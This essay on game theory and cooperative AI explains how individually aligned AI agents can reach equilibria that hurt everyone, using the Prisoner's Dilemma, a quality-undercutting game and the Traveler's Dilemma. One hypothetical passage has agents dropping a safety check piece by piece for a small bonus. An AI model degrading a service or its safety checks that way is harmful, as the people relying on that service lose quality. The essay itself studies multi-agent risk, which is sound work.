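# How individually aligned AI agents can reach equilibria that harm everyone

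## Games, equilibria and two meanings of alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act on the values and preferences of the people it works for. Nearly all research on AI safety has dealt with one system at a time, often with one human in mind, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). But AI agents increasingly interact with other AI agents. Assistants arrange meetings with other people's assistants, self-driving cars share roads, and pricing programs react to rival pricing programs. The outcome for each person then depends on what all the agents do. Researchers in the field of cooperative AI have argued that even agents whose goals match human goals exactly, or almost exactly, can settle into an outcome that every agent and every human involved rates as bad.

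The argument uses game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *game* consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a *utility function* for each player. An outcome is a combination of strategies, one per player. A player's utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. The absolute size of these numbers has no meaning on its own, because adding a constant to all of one player's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the preferences they describe.

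### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma, a small game, illustrates most of the vocabulary. The numbers used here come from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). Two agents each choose once, at the same time, and neither can make a binding promise. In each cell, the first number is the utility of the agent that picks the row, and the second is that of the agent that picks the column.

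| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a *best response* to what the others do if no alternative would give the player more. If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is strictly better in both cases, which makes it a *strictly dominant* strategy, and the same is true for the column agent. Defecting is still strictly better than cooperating if the agents can randomise (play a *mixed strategy*). Against an opponent that cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is exactly 1 more whatever p is.

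A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, in which both agents defect and each gets 1.

That outcome is also *Pareto-dominated*, meaning that another available outcome is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Mutual cooperation is better for both agents, since each gets 3. None of the other three outcomes is Pareto-dominated. In the two lopsided outcomes, for example, any change would leave the agent that gets 4 worse off.

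The reason is that the loss from defecting falls on the other agent. An agent that switches from cooperation to defection adds 1 to its own utility and takes 3 from the other's, whatever the other does. The utility function that guides the switch does not include that loss of 3. When both agents switch, each goes from 3 to 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. More skill at pursuing one's own utility does not help, because a more capable agent will only find the dominant strategy more reliably. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce failures among agents that share a goal, but warn that growing capability may make outcomes worse where incentives conflict.

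*Welfare* is the sum or average of the utilities of a stated group. Averaged over the two agents, it is 3 when both cooperate, 2 when one does and 1 when neither does. The *price of anarchy* compares welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium with welfare in the best outcome. Here these are 1 and 3, so equilibrium play loses two thirds of the attainable welfare.

The ratio can mislead, though, because it depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every number in the table changes neither the preferences nor the equilibrium, but the comparison becomes 101 to 103 and the loss looks trivial. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) state their results as differences in welfare divided by the range of the players' utilities. By that measure, the loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma is (3 − 1) / (4 − 0), or one half, and adding a constant does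 not change it.

An outcome can also have low welfare without being Pareto-dominated. In an example from the same paper, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the beachfront gets 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces the payoff to 3 each on the motorway or 0 each on the beachfront. The motorway is strictly dominant (3 beats 2, and 6 beats 0), so both cars take it and average welfare is 3, whereas splitting up would give 4. But this outcome is not Pareto-dominated, because each of the other three outcomes puts at least one car on the beachfront, where it gets at most 2. The claim about aligned agents concerns the harsher case, in which all the agents could do better at once but none has a reason to change its choice alone.

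### One shared objective, or several principals

An agent's *principal* is the person or group it acts for. Principals have their own utility functions over the same outcomes, and Sourbut and colleagues call a game with both agents and principals a delegation game. Only the agents choose actions, but each outcome has a utility for every agent and every principal. It is a failure of control when a car takes the motorway although its passenger wanted the sea view, and a failure of cooperation when two cars jam the motorway although each does what its passenger wants. An agent is *individually aligned* if its utility function matches its principal's, exactly or within a small stated error.

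The claim that individually aligned agents can reach equilibria that harm everyone has two readings. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the first in their main text. Several agents each have a utility function that almost matches a single human objective, which they describe as humanity's, but the only equilibrium of the game between the agents is terrible by that objective. Humanity is affected by the outcome but is not a player in the game.

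The second reading appears in a parenthesis in the paper, but it may be more realistic. In this reading, each agent perfectly serves a different group of people, and the groups' wishes conflict slightly. Both readings can have the same table of utilities and the same equilibrium.

The two readings differ in where the disagreement comes from. Under the first, it is an error in the agents, left over from imperfect training or specification, and better alignment work could in principle shrink it. Under the second, the disagreement comes from the principals, and the agents have no errors that better alignment to their own principals could correct.

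The first reading can apply even when a developer trains all the agents in the same way and gives them the same small error, provided that the error concerns the agent itself. Otherwise, the agents would have the same utility function and would not disagree. Suppose two copies of one program both care about the quality of a joint service and both slightly prefer to save their own effort. The code for this preference is identical, but "own" refers to a different agent in each copy, so the copies rank the outcomes differently. Hammond and colleagues make the same distinction with two agents that both want a prize only one can win, which makes them rivals even though their objectives are symmetric.

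On the second reading, the Prisoner's Dilemma already proves a weak version of the claim. If each agent's utility function is an exact copy of its principal's, individual alignment is perfect, yet both principals get 1 when both could have had 3. But these principals disagree a great deal. When only one agent defects, its principal gets the best result in the table and the other principal gets the worst. It is unsurprising that faithful agents of such sharply opposed people do badly, and Hammond and colleagues concede that aligned agents can do less to improve matters when their principals are badly at odds.

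Under the first reading, the Prisoner's Dilemma is even weaker evidence. Suppose the human objective is the average of the two agents' utilities, which ranges from 1 to 3 across the table. In the lopsided outcomes the average is 2, while the agents' utilities are 0 and 4. Each agent is therefore off by 2, which is as much as the objective's whole range and too much to call the agent almost aligned. The main question is therefore how small the disagreement can be before the bad equilibrium disappears.

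### Where the claim comes from

The research programme on this problem took shape in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which separates "vertical" problems, between a principal and its agent, from "horizontal" ones, between several principals whose preferences all count. Alignment research works on the vertical kind. When it succeeds, a human and a machine have purely common interests, but this does not determine how well they will get on with other such pairs.

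Dafoe and colleagues also sorted games by how far the players' interests agree. In games of pure common interest, whatever benefits one player benefits the others. In games of pure conflict, one player's gain is always another's loss. Games in between, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, have mixed motives. When two players are in pure conflict, no outcome Pareto-dominates another, so they cannot reach an outcome that is bad for both. The field's best-known successes with several agents (chess, Go, two-player poker) all came from pure conflict, where this problem cannot arise. In a rough count of citations, Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent references in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare among possible games. In a standard catalogue of 144 games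 with two players and two strategies each, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

Two later works support the stronger claim that *nearly complete* agreement can still end in disaster. Conitzer and Oesterheld described a game in which two agents care almost only about the quality of a joint service, but whichever chooses the lower quality gets a small bonus. In the game's only equilibrium, both choose the lowest quality. Sourbut and colleagues proved that principals can lose nearly the whole range of welfare in a game's only equilibrium even when every agent is capable and perfectly aligned with its own principal. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues headed their discussion of the implications for AI safety "Alignment is Not Enough". The two formal results show that such games exist, but judging how often real agents will play them requires other evidence.

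### Bad equilibria and other ways to fail

Groups of agents can do harm in several ways that have little to do with bad equilibria. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to coordinate their actions, from conflict, which covers any Pareto-dominated outcome in a mixed-motive game. The equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example of conflict. They add collusion, where agents cooperate in ways that harm outsiders, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high for customers.

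Their own example of miscoordination shows the difference. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull to the right) and another on Indian rules (pull to the left). When paired in simulated traffic, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning. The agents shared a goal and still reached a bad outcome, but it was not an equilibrium, because either car could have fixed the problem alone by moving to the other side.

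In a more famous case, from the spring of 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for more than a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices for over a week and worked out the rules behind them, as he recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and a few hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

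Each rule makes some sense on its own. The first keeps a seller's price just below the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook used the second because it did not have the book and needed a margin to cover buying profnath's copy to fill an order. Together the rules multiplied both prices by about 1.268 per round, doubling them roughly every three days. The peak of $23,698,655.93 came on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) also gives that date.

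The book's runaway pricing is a different problem from the Prisoner's Dilemma, although Conitzer (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk with the same title as the paper, moves from the book to the game of nearly aligned agents within a couple of minutes. The sellers' prices never settled, and the two pricing rules would have left them unchanged only if both were zero. Neither seller was playing a best response. Used copies were listed on the same page from $35.54, so a seller asking millions could expect no buyer. Whatever the other did, either seller would have gained by naming a sensible price or putting a ceiling into its software. Hammond and colleagues class such feedback loops as destabilising dynamics, together with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes and high-frequency trading programs made the fall worse.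 A crude safeguard can be enough for such processes, and stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast.

The fly book's prices took even less to fix. On 19 April, after someone had evidently noticed the problem, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's rule then set its price at $134.97. One seller had looked at what its program was doing, changed it without asking anybody, and was better off. An agent in the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma can't gain this way, however closely it looks, because its utility falls from 1 to 0 if it changes course alone.

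## Two nearly aligned agents with one bad equilibrium

Conitzer and Oesterheld found the same trap in a game where the agents disagree far less than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, a whole number from 0 to 7, without seeing the other's choice. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality, q, is the lower of the two numbers. Human utility is q. Each agent's utility is q plus a bonus, which is 4 if the agent chose the lower quality, 2 if the two tied and 0 if it chose the higher. The bonus could stand for effort saved.

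| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9, 9 (7) | 6, 10 (6) | 5, 9 (5) | 4, 8 (4) | 3, 7 (3) | 2, 6 (2) | 1, 5 (1) | 0, 4 (0) |
| **6** | 10, 6 (6) | 8, 8 (6) | 5, 9 (5) | 4, 8 (4) | 3, 7 (3) | 2, 6 (2) | 1, 5 (1) | 0, 4 (0) |
| **5** | 9, 5 (5) | 9, 5 (5) | 7, 7 (5) | 4, 8 (4) | 3, 7 (3) | 2, 6 (2) | 1, 5 (1) | 0, 4 (0) |
| **4** | 8, 4 (4) | 8, 4 (4) | 8, 4 (4) | 6, 6 (4) | 3, 7 (3) | 2, 6 (2) | 1, 5 (1) | 0, 4 (0) |
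| **3** | 7, 3 (3) | 7, 3 (3) | 7, 3 (3) | 7, 3 (3) | 5, 5 (3) | 2, 6 (2) | 1, 5 (1) | 0, 4 (0) |
| **2** | 6, 2 (2) | 6, 2 (2) | 6, 2 (2) | 6, 2 (2) | 6, 2 (2) | 4, 4 (2) | 1, 5 (1) | 0, 4 (0) |
| **1** | 5, 1 (1) | 5, 1 (1) | 5, 1 (1) | 5, 1 (1) | 5, 1 (1) | 5, 1 (1) | 3, 3 (1) | 0, 4 (0) |
| **0** | 4, 0 (0) | 4, 0 (0) | 4, 0 (0) | 4, 0 (0) | 4, 0 (0) | 4, 0 (0) | 4, 0 (0) | 2, 2 (0) |

As before, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent that picks the row, and the number in brackets is human utility. If the row agent picks 5 and the column agent picks 7, then q is 5, the row agent gets 5 + 4 = 9 and the column agent gets 5. Ties are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The row agent gets the bonus in cells below the diagonal, and the column agent gets it in cells above.

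The two agents' utilities in each cell add up to 2q + 4, so their average is always q + 2. This average is perfectly aligned with the human objective, q, because adding a constant makes no difference. The agents conflict only over which of them gets a bonus of fixed size. Without the constant 2, each agent's utility is q + 2, q or q − 2, so it is never more than 2 away from the human objective, which ranges over 7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap was as large as the objective's whole range. A larger version of this game, on Conitzer's slides for *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, has a gap of 11 on a scale of 100, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels can bring the alignment arbitrarily close to perfect.

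### Undercutting

Suppose that both agents choose 7 and get 9 each. An agent that drops to 6 gives up 1 in quality but receives the whole bonus instead of half, so it gets 10. Similarly, from a tie at any quality k above 0, undercutting by 1 raises an agent's payoff from k + 2 to (k − 1) + 4, or k + 3. The other agent's payoff falls from k + 2 to k − 1, and the humans lose 1. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma changed the two agents' payoffs by the same amounts.

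Unequal choices are not stable either, because the agent with the higher quality gets no bonus and would gain 2 by matching the other agent's choice. That leaves (0, 0), where each agent gets 2. If one agent alone chose a higher quality, q would stay at 0 and the other agent would get the whole bonus. So (0, 0) is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises.

If the agents took turns, each making its best reply to the other's last choice, they would go from (7, 7) through (7, 6), (5, 6), (5, 4), (3, 4), (3, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 0) to (0, 0). Each move benefits the agent that makes it, the first by 1, the next six by 3 each and the last by 2. Yet each agent ends with 2 instead of 9, and human utility falls from 7 to 0.

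Of the 63 other cells in the table, 37 Pareto-dominate the equilibrium. These are all the cells with an overall quality of at least 2, plus the tie at 1. Conitzer said in his talk that everything about the game looks favourable, since the top left corner is good for everybody and moving away from it is bad for everybody. This is true when the agents move together, because each step down the diagonal lowers both payoffs by 1. But an agent that steps down alone from the corner raises its own payoff from 9 to 10, which is enough to start the descent to the equilibrium.

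### Why 0 is the only rationalizable choice

An equilibrium argument shows that agents who expect (0, 0) have no reason to leave it, but it does not explain why they would expect it. Conitzer and Oesterheld make the stronger claim that 0 is the only *rationalizable* strategy in the game.

One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff against every choice the other player could make. The dominating strategy may be mixed, in which case the comparison uses its average payoff. A rational player never plays a strictly dominated strategy, so we can eliminate such strategies for both players. Other strategies may then become strictly dominated, and we can eliminate those too. The rationalizable strategies are the ones that remain when no strictly dominated strategies are left.

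No single quality level strictly dominates 7. Level 6 comes close. It gives 10 instead of 9 against an opponent at 7, and 8 instead of 6 against an opponent at 6. But against an opponent at 5 or lower, 6 and 7 give the same payoff because the agent is the higher chooser with either. Level 6 therefore dominates 7 only *weakly*, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Moro, Auday and Tohmé use weak dominance to explain the descent in an older version of the game. Weak dominance is a less secure basis for the descent, because an agent that is certain of facing a 5 loses nothing by preferring 7 to 6.

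A mixed strategy closes the gap. Let the agent play 6 with probability 0.88 and each of the six levels from 0 to 5 with probability 0.02. Against 7 it gets 10 with probability 0.88, and otherwise 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, depending on which of the low levels comes up. The average is 8.8 + 0.02 × 39 = 9.58, which is more than the 9 that level 7 gets. The same calculation for all eight opposing choices gives:

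| Other agent's choice | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Playing 7** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Playing the mix** | 9.58 | 7.82 | 5.14 | 4.16 | 3.16 | 2.14 | 1.10 | 0.04 |

The mix does better than 7 in every column, so it strictly dominates 7. The small probabilities on the low levels break the ties that level 6 leaves. They must be small because very low choices do badly against 7. Any equal probability below 1/21 on each of the six levels works.

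We can also see without a mix that 7 is never an agent's best choice, whatever it believes about the other. If the highest level it thinks the other might choose is below 7, matching that level beats choosing 7, because it earns 2 more when the other chooses that level and the same when the other goes lower. If the highest level is 7, choosing 6 beats choosing 7.

With 7 gone for both agents, the argument repeats one level down. Suppose that the levels from 0 to n remain. Give probability 0.02 to each level from 0 to n − 2 and the rest to n − 1, and compare this mix with level n:

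- Against n, the mix gains 1 − 0.01 × n(n − 1) over level n. This is 0.58 when n is 7 and rises towards 1 as n falls.
- Against n − 1, the mix usually ties and so gains 2. The rest of the time it plays a lower level, which can never cost it more than 2, and the probability of that is at most 0.12.
- Against any lower choice, the gain is the same as in the table above. Against 3, for example, it is always 0.16, since every level higher than 3 gives exactly 3.

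So 6 goes next, then 5, 4, 3 and 2. In the last round only 1 and 0 remain, and the mix is just 0. This leaves a small Prisoner's Dilemma, in which choosing 0 gives 4 instead of 3 if the other agent chooses 1, and 2 instead of 0 if the other agent chooses 0.

The full removal takes seven rounds and can't be done in fewer. Each level from 0 to 6 is the unique best reply to the level just above it, so it can't be strictly dominated until that level has been removed. No Nash equilibrium, pure or randomised, can use a strategy that this process removes, so (0, 0) is the only one.

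### The Traveler's Dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu published the original version of the game in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (1994) and retold it in a 2007 *Scientific American* article of the same name. Two travellers, Lucy and Pete, come home from a remote Pacific island with identical antiques, which the airline has damaged. The manager doesn't know what the antiques are worth and expects the travellers to inflate the price. He asks each of them to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the numbers agree, he pays each of them that amount. If they differ, he takes the lower number as the true price and pays $2 more than that to whoever wrote it and $2 less to the other. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44.

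Lucy first thinks of writing 100. Then she notices that 99 would get her $101 if Pete wrote 100. Pete will have noticed the same, so she considers 98, which is better against 99. The same reasoning continues down to 2. Both travellers write 2 and get $2 each, when they could have had $100.

The quality game is Basu's game with the top claim cut from $100 to $9. A quality of 0 corresponds to a claim of $2 and a quality of 7 to a claim of $9, and each agent's payoff in the table equals what the airline would pay. Conitzer and Oesterheld add the humans who depend on the outcome. In Basu's story the third party is the airline, which benefits from the descent because it pays $4 in total instead of $200. In another of Basu's examples, two firms undercut each other's prices and their customers benefit. The equilibrium has the same cause in all these cases, but whether it is good or bad for third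 parties depends on what the numbers stand for.

Basu wanted to question economists' narrow view of rational behaviour and the libertarian idea that selfish choices lead to efficient results, and to draw attention to what he called a paradox of rationality. The Nash equilibrium and the other solution concepts he lists all lead to (2, 2), but he thought that hardly anyone, on reflection, would expect to play 2, and that players who reject it will earn far more. Basu wrote in the 1994 paper that "all intuition seems to militate against all formal reasoning" in the game, a line quoted in Futility Closet's *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2013).

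Basu thought his game more puzzling than the Prisoner's Dilemma, although players in either game do better if both ignore the theory. The difference is that defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is strictly dominant, so it requires no prediction about the other player. In Basu's game, 2 is the best choice only if the other traveller writes 2 or 3, and against anything higher Lucy should write a larger number. In the quality game, 0 is a best reply only to 0 and 1. Against an opponent who chooses 7, it yields 4, whereas 6 yields 10. The case for the lowest number therefore depends entirely on predicting that the other player will also go through the whole chain of reasoning.

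Basu found it hard to define "a large number" in a way that would let two clever and ruthless players tacitly agree to pick one. If large means 90 to 99, then 98 is at least as good as 99 against every number in the set, so both players rule out 99. The same reasoning then rules out 98, and so on until the set is empty. He concluded that he would play something like 95 anyway, ignore the argument for going one lower and expect his opponent to do the same. He described this as a kind of meta-rationality and admitted that it is hard to formalise.

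### What the proof assumes

The proof that both agents choose 0 requires more than rational agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* calls a player rational if no other available choice has a higher expected utility, given the player's beliefs about the others. Rationality alone rules out only level 7 in the quality game. To rule out 6, an agent must also believe that the other agent is rational and so won't play 7. To rule out 5, it must also believe that the other agent believes the same about it. Ruling out every level above 0 takes seven rounds, which require the agent's own rationality and six layers of belief. Basu's game, with 99 possible claims, takes 98 rounds.

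Game theorists usually assume *common knowledge of rationality*, meaning that both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The survey *Epistemic game theory* cites the well-known result that common belief in rationality is equivalent to the repeated removal of dominated strategies. Basu thinks this assumption is the source of the problem. In a sidebar to his article, *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, he compares it with the universal set of early set theory, which seemed obviously to exist until mathematicians traced several paradoxes to it. Adam Brandenburger, a game theorist at New York University, replied in a letter, *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory*, that no new logic is needed. In his view, game theory already has theorems on what players must believe for a Nash equilibrium to emerge, the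 conditions are very stringent, and rationality alone is far from enough. The two disagree about how much of game theory is in trouble, but both think the problem lies in what players believe about each other.

Doubt about whether the other agent will choose 0 can make a higher number the better choice. Suppose an agent thinks that with probability p the other agent is a simple program that always chooses 7, and that otherwise it will choose 0. Choosing 6 then yields 10p on average, and choosing 0 yields 4p + 2(1 − p), so 6 is better when p is more than 1/4. In Basu's game, where high claims can win more, writing 99 is better than writing 2 when the corresponding probability is more than 2/99, or about 2%. Science News' *Traveler's Dilemma* describes a model by David Wolpert in which players who are not certain of each other's rationality mostly bid in the high 90s. In his slides, Conitzer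 asks whether human cognitive limits keep people out of such tragedies, and whether designers should copy those limits in AI agents. Agents that learn by trial and error may reach 0 without any beliefs about each other's rationality, since Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only their own utility to converge to it.

The other assumptions concern the rules of the game. The agents choose simultaneously, so neither sees the other's choice before making its own. If one agent instead chose first and the other saw its choice, the outcome would be much better. The second agent's best reply to any quality above 0 is to go one lower, so the first agent opens with 7, since any lower number would get it less. The outcome is (7, 6), with utilities of 6 for the first agent, 10 for the second and 6 for the humans, compared with 0 under simultaneous choice. In the Prisoner's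 Dilemma, by contrast, moving in turn doesn't remove the bad outcome, because the second player defects whatever the first does, and so the first defects too.

It also matters that the agents play only once. If they play repeatedly with no fixed end, each can choose 7 for as long as both have always done so, and 0 forever after any departure. Conitzer and Oesterheld call the Prisoner's Dilemma version of this strategy the grim trigger. Suppose each agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. Keeping to 7 yields 9 in every round, while undercutting yields 10 once and 2 in every round after that. Keeping to 7 is therefore at least as good if 9 ≥ 10(1 − γ) + 2γ, or γ ≥ 1/8, so even very impatient agents could sustain the best outcome. But choosing 0 in every round is still an equilibrium too. If both agents know which round is the last, backward reasoning applies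 again. They choose 0 in the last round, so they have no reason to keep to 7 in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Finally, the rules exclude binding agreements. Two agents that could sign an enforceable contract to deliver 7 would each gain 7. An unenforceable promise would not help, because an agent that believes the other's promise of 7 does best by delivering 6. More modest commitments can still help. If a rule forbade any quality below 5, the same proof would work with 5 in place of 0, and the humans would get 5. One agent could also improve the outcome alone by visibly binding itself to 7, which would put it in the position of the agent that moves first.

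Removing dominated strategies treats the other agent's choice as independent of one's own. Two copies of one program might question this, since each might expect the other to choose whatever it chooses. Then only ties seem possible, and the best of them is at 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss this reasoning for the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* evaluates a choice by what it would expect to happen given that it made that choice, so it cooperates with its copy. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its choice causes, and it does not cooperate because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Philosophers have argued over the two theories since Robert Nozick pointed out the conflict in 1969, but Conitzer and Oesterheld find little guidance in this literature on how to build an agent that follows the evidential one.

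## How small the conflict can be, and what people do when it is small

A bonus of 4 is large in a game where quality runs only from 0 to 7, but the bad equilibrium depends on how large the bonus is relative to the step between neighbouring quality levels. If B is the bonus and d is the step, which is 1 in the table, each agent in a tie at quality k gets k + B/2. An agent that undercuts by one step gets k − d + B, which is B/2 − d more, so undercutting pays only if B is greater than 2d.

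If the bonus B is smaller than 2d, an agent that undercuts the other loses more in quality than it gains from the bonus. For example, if B and d are both 1, an agent that drops from quality 7 to 6 lowers its payoff from 7.5 to 7. Raising quality above the other agent's also lowers its payoff, because q stays the same and the agent loses its half of the bonus. Every tie is therefore an equilibrium, including those at 7 and 0. Once the bonus exceeds 2d, even slightly, only the tie at 0 is an equilibrium. The argument that no belief about the other agent justifies the top level requires only that undercutting raise the agent's payoff by some amount, however small, so it works level by level for any bonus above 2d.

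The range of quality doesn't appear in this condition. We can therefore divide the range from 0 to 7 into finer steps and shrink the bonus along with them:

| Step d | Bonus B | Largest gap between an agent's utility and q, ignoring a constant | Gain from the first undercut | Rounds of elimination | Quality in the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 (29% of the range) | 1 | 7 | 0 |
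| 1 | 3 | 1.5 (21%) | 0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 (2.1%) | 0.05 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.015 (0.2%) | 0.005 | 700 | 0 |

In the last row, each agent is within 0.015 of the human objective at every outcome, and the humans still lose all 7 units of quality. In this way, Conitzer and Oesterheld can make the alignment as close to perfect as they like without preventing the loss. If quality can take any value in the range, there is always a cut smaller than half the bonus, so any positive bonus is enough to cause it.

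Whether a small bonus is dangerous therefore depends on how small a cut in quality an agent can make. Suppose that each of two agents either runs a safety check worth 1 unit of quality or skips it, and that being the only one to skip it brings a bonus of 0.03. An agent that expects the other to run the check has no reason to skip it. But if the agents can drop the check in a hundred parts worth 0.01 each, the same bonus outweighs the loss from dropping one part, and quality starts to fall.

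The finer steps shrink the conflict without moving the equilibrium, but they also make the equilibrium a less convincing prediction of what reasoning agents would do. With 700 rounds of elimination, an agent that reaches 0 by reasoning alone needs 699 layers of belief about the other agent's rationality, compared with six in the original table.

### How much more the agents would have to care

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how much players would have to care about total welfare before a best outcome became stable. They add α times the sum of all players' utilities to each player's own utility. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α for which some outcome with the highest total utility is a Nash equilibrium. Adding a constant to the utilities does not change this level, which is an advantage over the price of anarchy.

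In a game with a single best outcome, the selfishness level is the largest ratio of a player's gain to the loss in total welfare among all profitable moves away from that outcome. In Basu's game, b is both the reward for the lower claim and the penalty for the higher one. A traveller who goes from 100 to 99 while the other stays at 100 gains b − 1, and the total falls from 200 to 198, so the ratio is (b − 1)/2. Larger cuts have lower ratios because the traveller gains less and the total falls further.

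The quality game's bonus B corresponds to 2b, since the lower chooser gets b more than in a tie and the higher chooser gets b less. So b is 2 and the selfishness level is 1/2. The agents' utilities add up to 2q + 4, and half of that is q + 2. Adding this to an agent's utility doubles its weight on q and leaves its weight on the bonus unchanged. An agent that drops one step from (7, 7) now loses 2 on quality and gains 2 in bonus, so it has no incentive to drop. Halving the bonus to 2 would also remove the incentive, and would put the game exactly at the threshold of 2d.

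The extra weight makes the best outcome an equilibrium but doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. At α = 1/2, all eight ties are equilibria. The tie at 0 is an equilibrium however much weight the agents put on q, because neither can raise q alone. Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter definition requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that it often makes the level infinite. In their example, two players get something only if both choose A. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, however much they care about the total. The quality game would also have an infinite level under that definition.

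The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier also has a selfishness level of 1/2, since a defector gains 1 and the total falls from 6 to 4. By this measure, the quality game's agents are as selfish as the prisoners, which the distance between utilities doesn't show. Making the steps smaller doesn't lower the level. If the bonus is always three times the step, the level is 1/4 whether the step is 1 or 0.01. If the bonus is fixed while the steps shrink, the level grows without limit. Apt and Schäfer prove a similar result for two firms that sell the same product and can set any price. A firm can take the whole market with an arbitrarily small price cut, so its gain is large compared with the loss in total profit, and the selfishness level is infinite.

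### Agents that ignore small gains

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain anything by changing its strategy alone. An *approximate equilibrium* allows such gains up to a small stated amount. If that amount is 1, then (7, 7) qualifies, because an agent that leaves it can get at most 10 instead of 9. In the finest version of the game, an agent gives up only 0.005 by staying. An agent that estimates its payoffs roughly, or that loses a little by changing its plans, might never switch for so small a gain.

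Two agents that ignore gains of up to 1 could therefore stay at 7 indefinitely. They could also stay at any other tie, since undercutting gains 1 at every tie above 0 and is impossible at 0. But ignoring such small gains prevents only the first undercut. If one agent slips to 6, the other is left with 6 and can get 9 by choosing 5, a gain of 3, which is more than it is willing to ignore. In general, the first undercut gains B/2 − d and the reply to it gains B − d, which is four times as much in the finest version.

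More exact optimisers would not stay at 7, because they would notice and take a gain of 0.005 as readily as a gain of 5. So if the two agents got better at pursuing their own utility, they could move from the best outcome to the worst even though neither agent's values had changed.

### What people claim

Economists have tested how much small gains matter to people by running the Traveler's Dilemma with bonuses of very different sizes. In the best-known experiment, C. Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt (1999) had economics students at the University of Virginia play for money. According to Basu, the students received $6 for taking part and kept whatever they won. They could claim any whole number of cents from 80 to 200, and the reward and penalty, b, ranged from 5 to 80 cents between runs. Because b was always more than 1 cent, undercutting the other player's claim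 by a cent earned more than matching it, and the only equilibrium in every run was 80.

The average claim was 180 when b was 5 cents and 120 when b was 80 cents. The students played repeatedly, so they had a chance to learn the equilibrium. Over time, claims fell towards the equilibrium of 80 when b was large. But they rose towards 200 when b was small, so lack of practice can't explain the high claims.

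Goeree and Holt found a sharper contrast in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), where students played the game only once and could claim between 180 and 300 cents. When the bonus was 180 cents, the average claim was 201 and most players chose the equilibrium claim. When the bonus was 5 cents, the average was 280 and most players chose the highest possible claim.

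Students may fail to follow the reasoning down to the lowest number. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, tested that explanation on 51 members of the Game Theory Society, nearly all of them professionals. The experts played Basu's original game, with claims from $2 to $100 and a bonus of $2. Each submitted one strategy, either a single number or a random mix of numbers, for use against all 50 others, and stated what they expected the others to play on average. One expert, drawn at random, would receive $20 times the average payoff of their strategy.

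According to Basu, 45 of the experts chose a single number:

| Claim | Experts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 |
| 95 to 99 | 23 |
| 2 (the equilibrium) | 3 |
| Any other number | 9 |

The winner averaged $85 a game and received $1,700. The three experts who played the equilibrium, a claim of 2, did very badly because that claim earns at most $4 a game.

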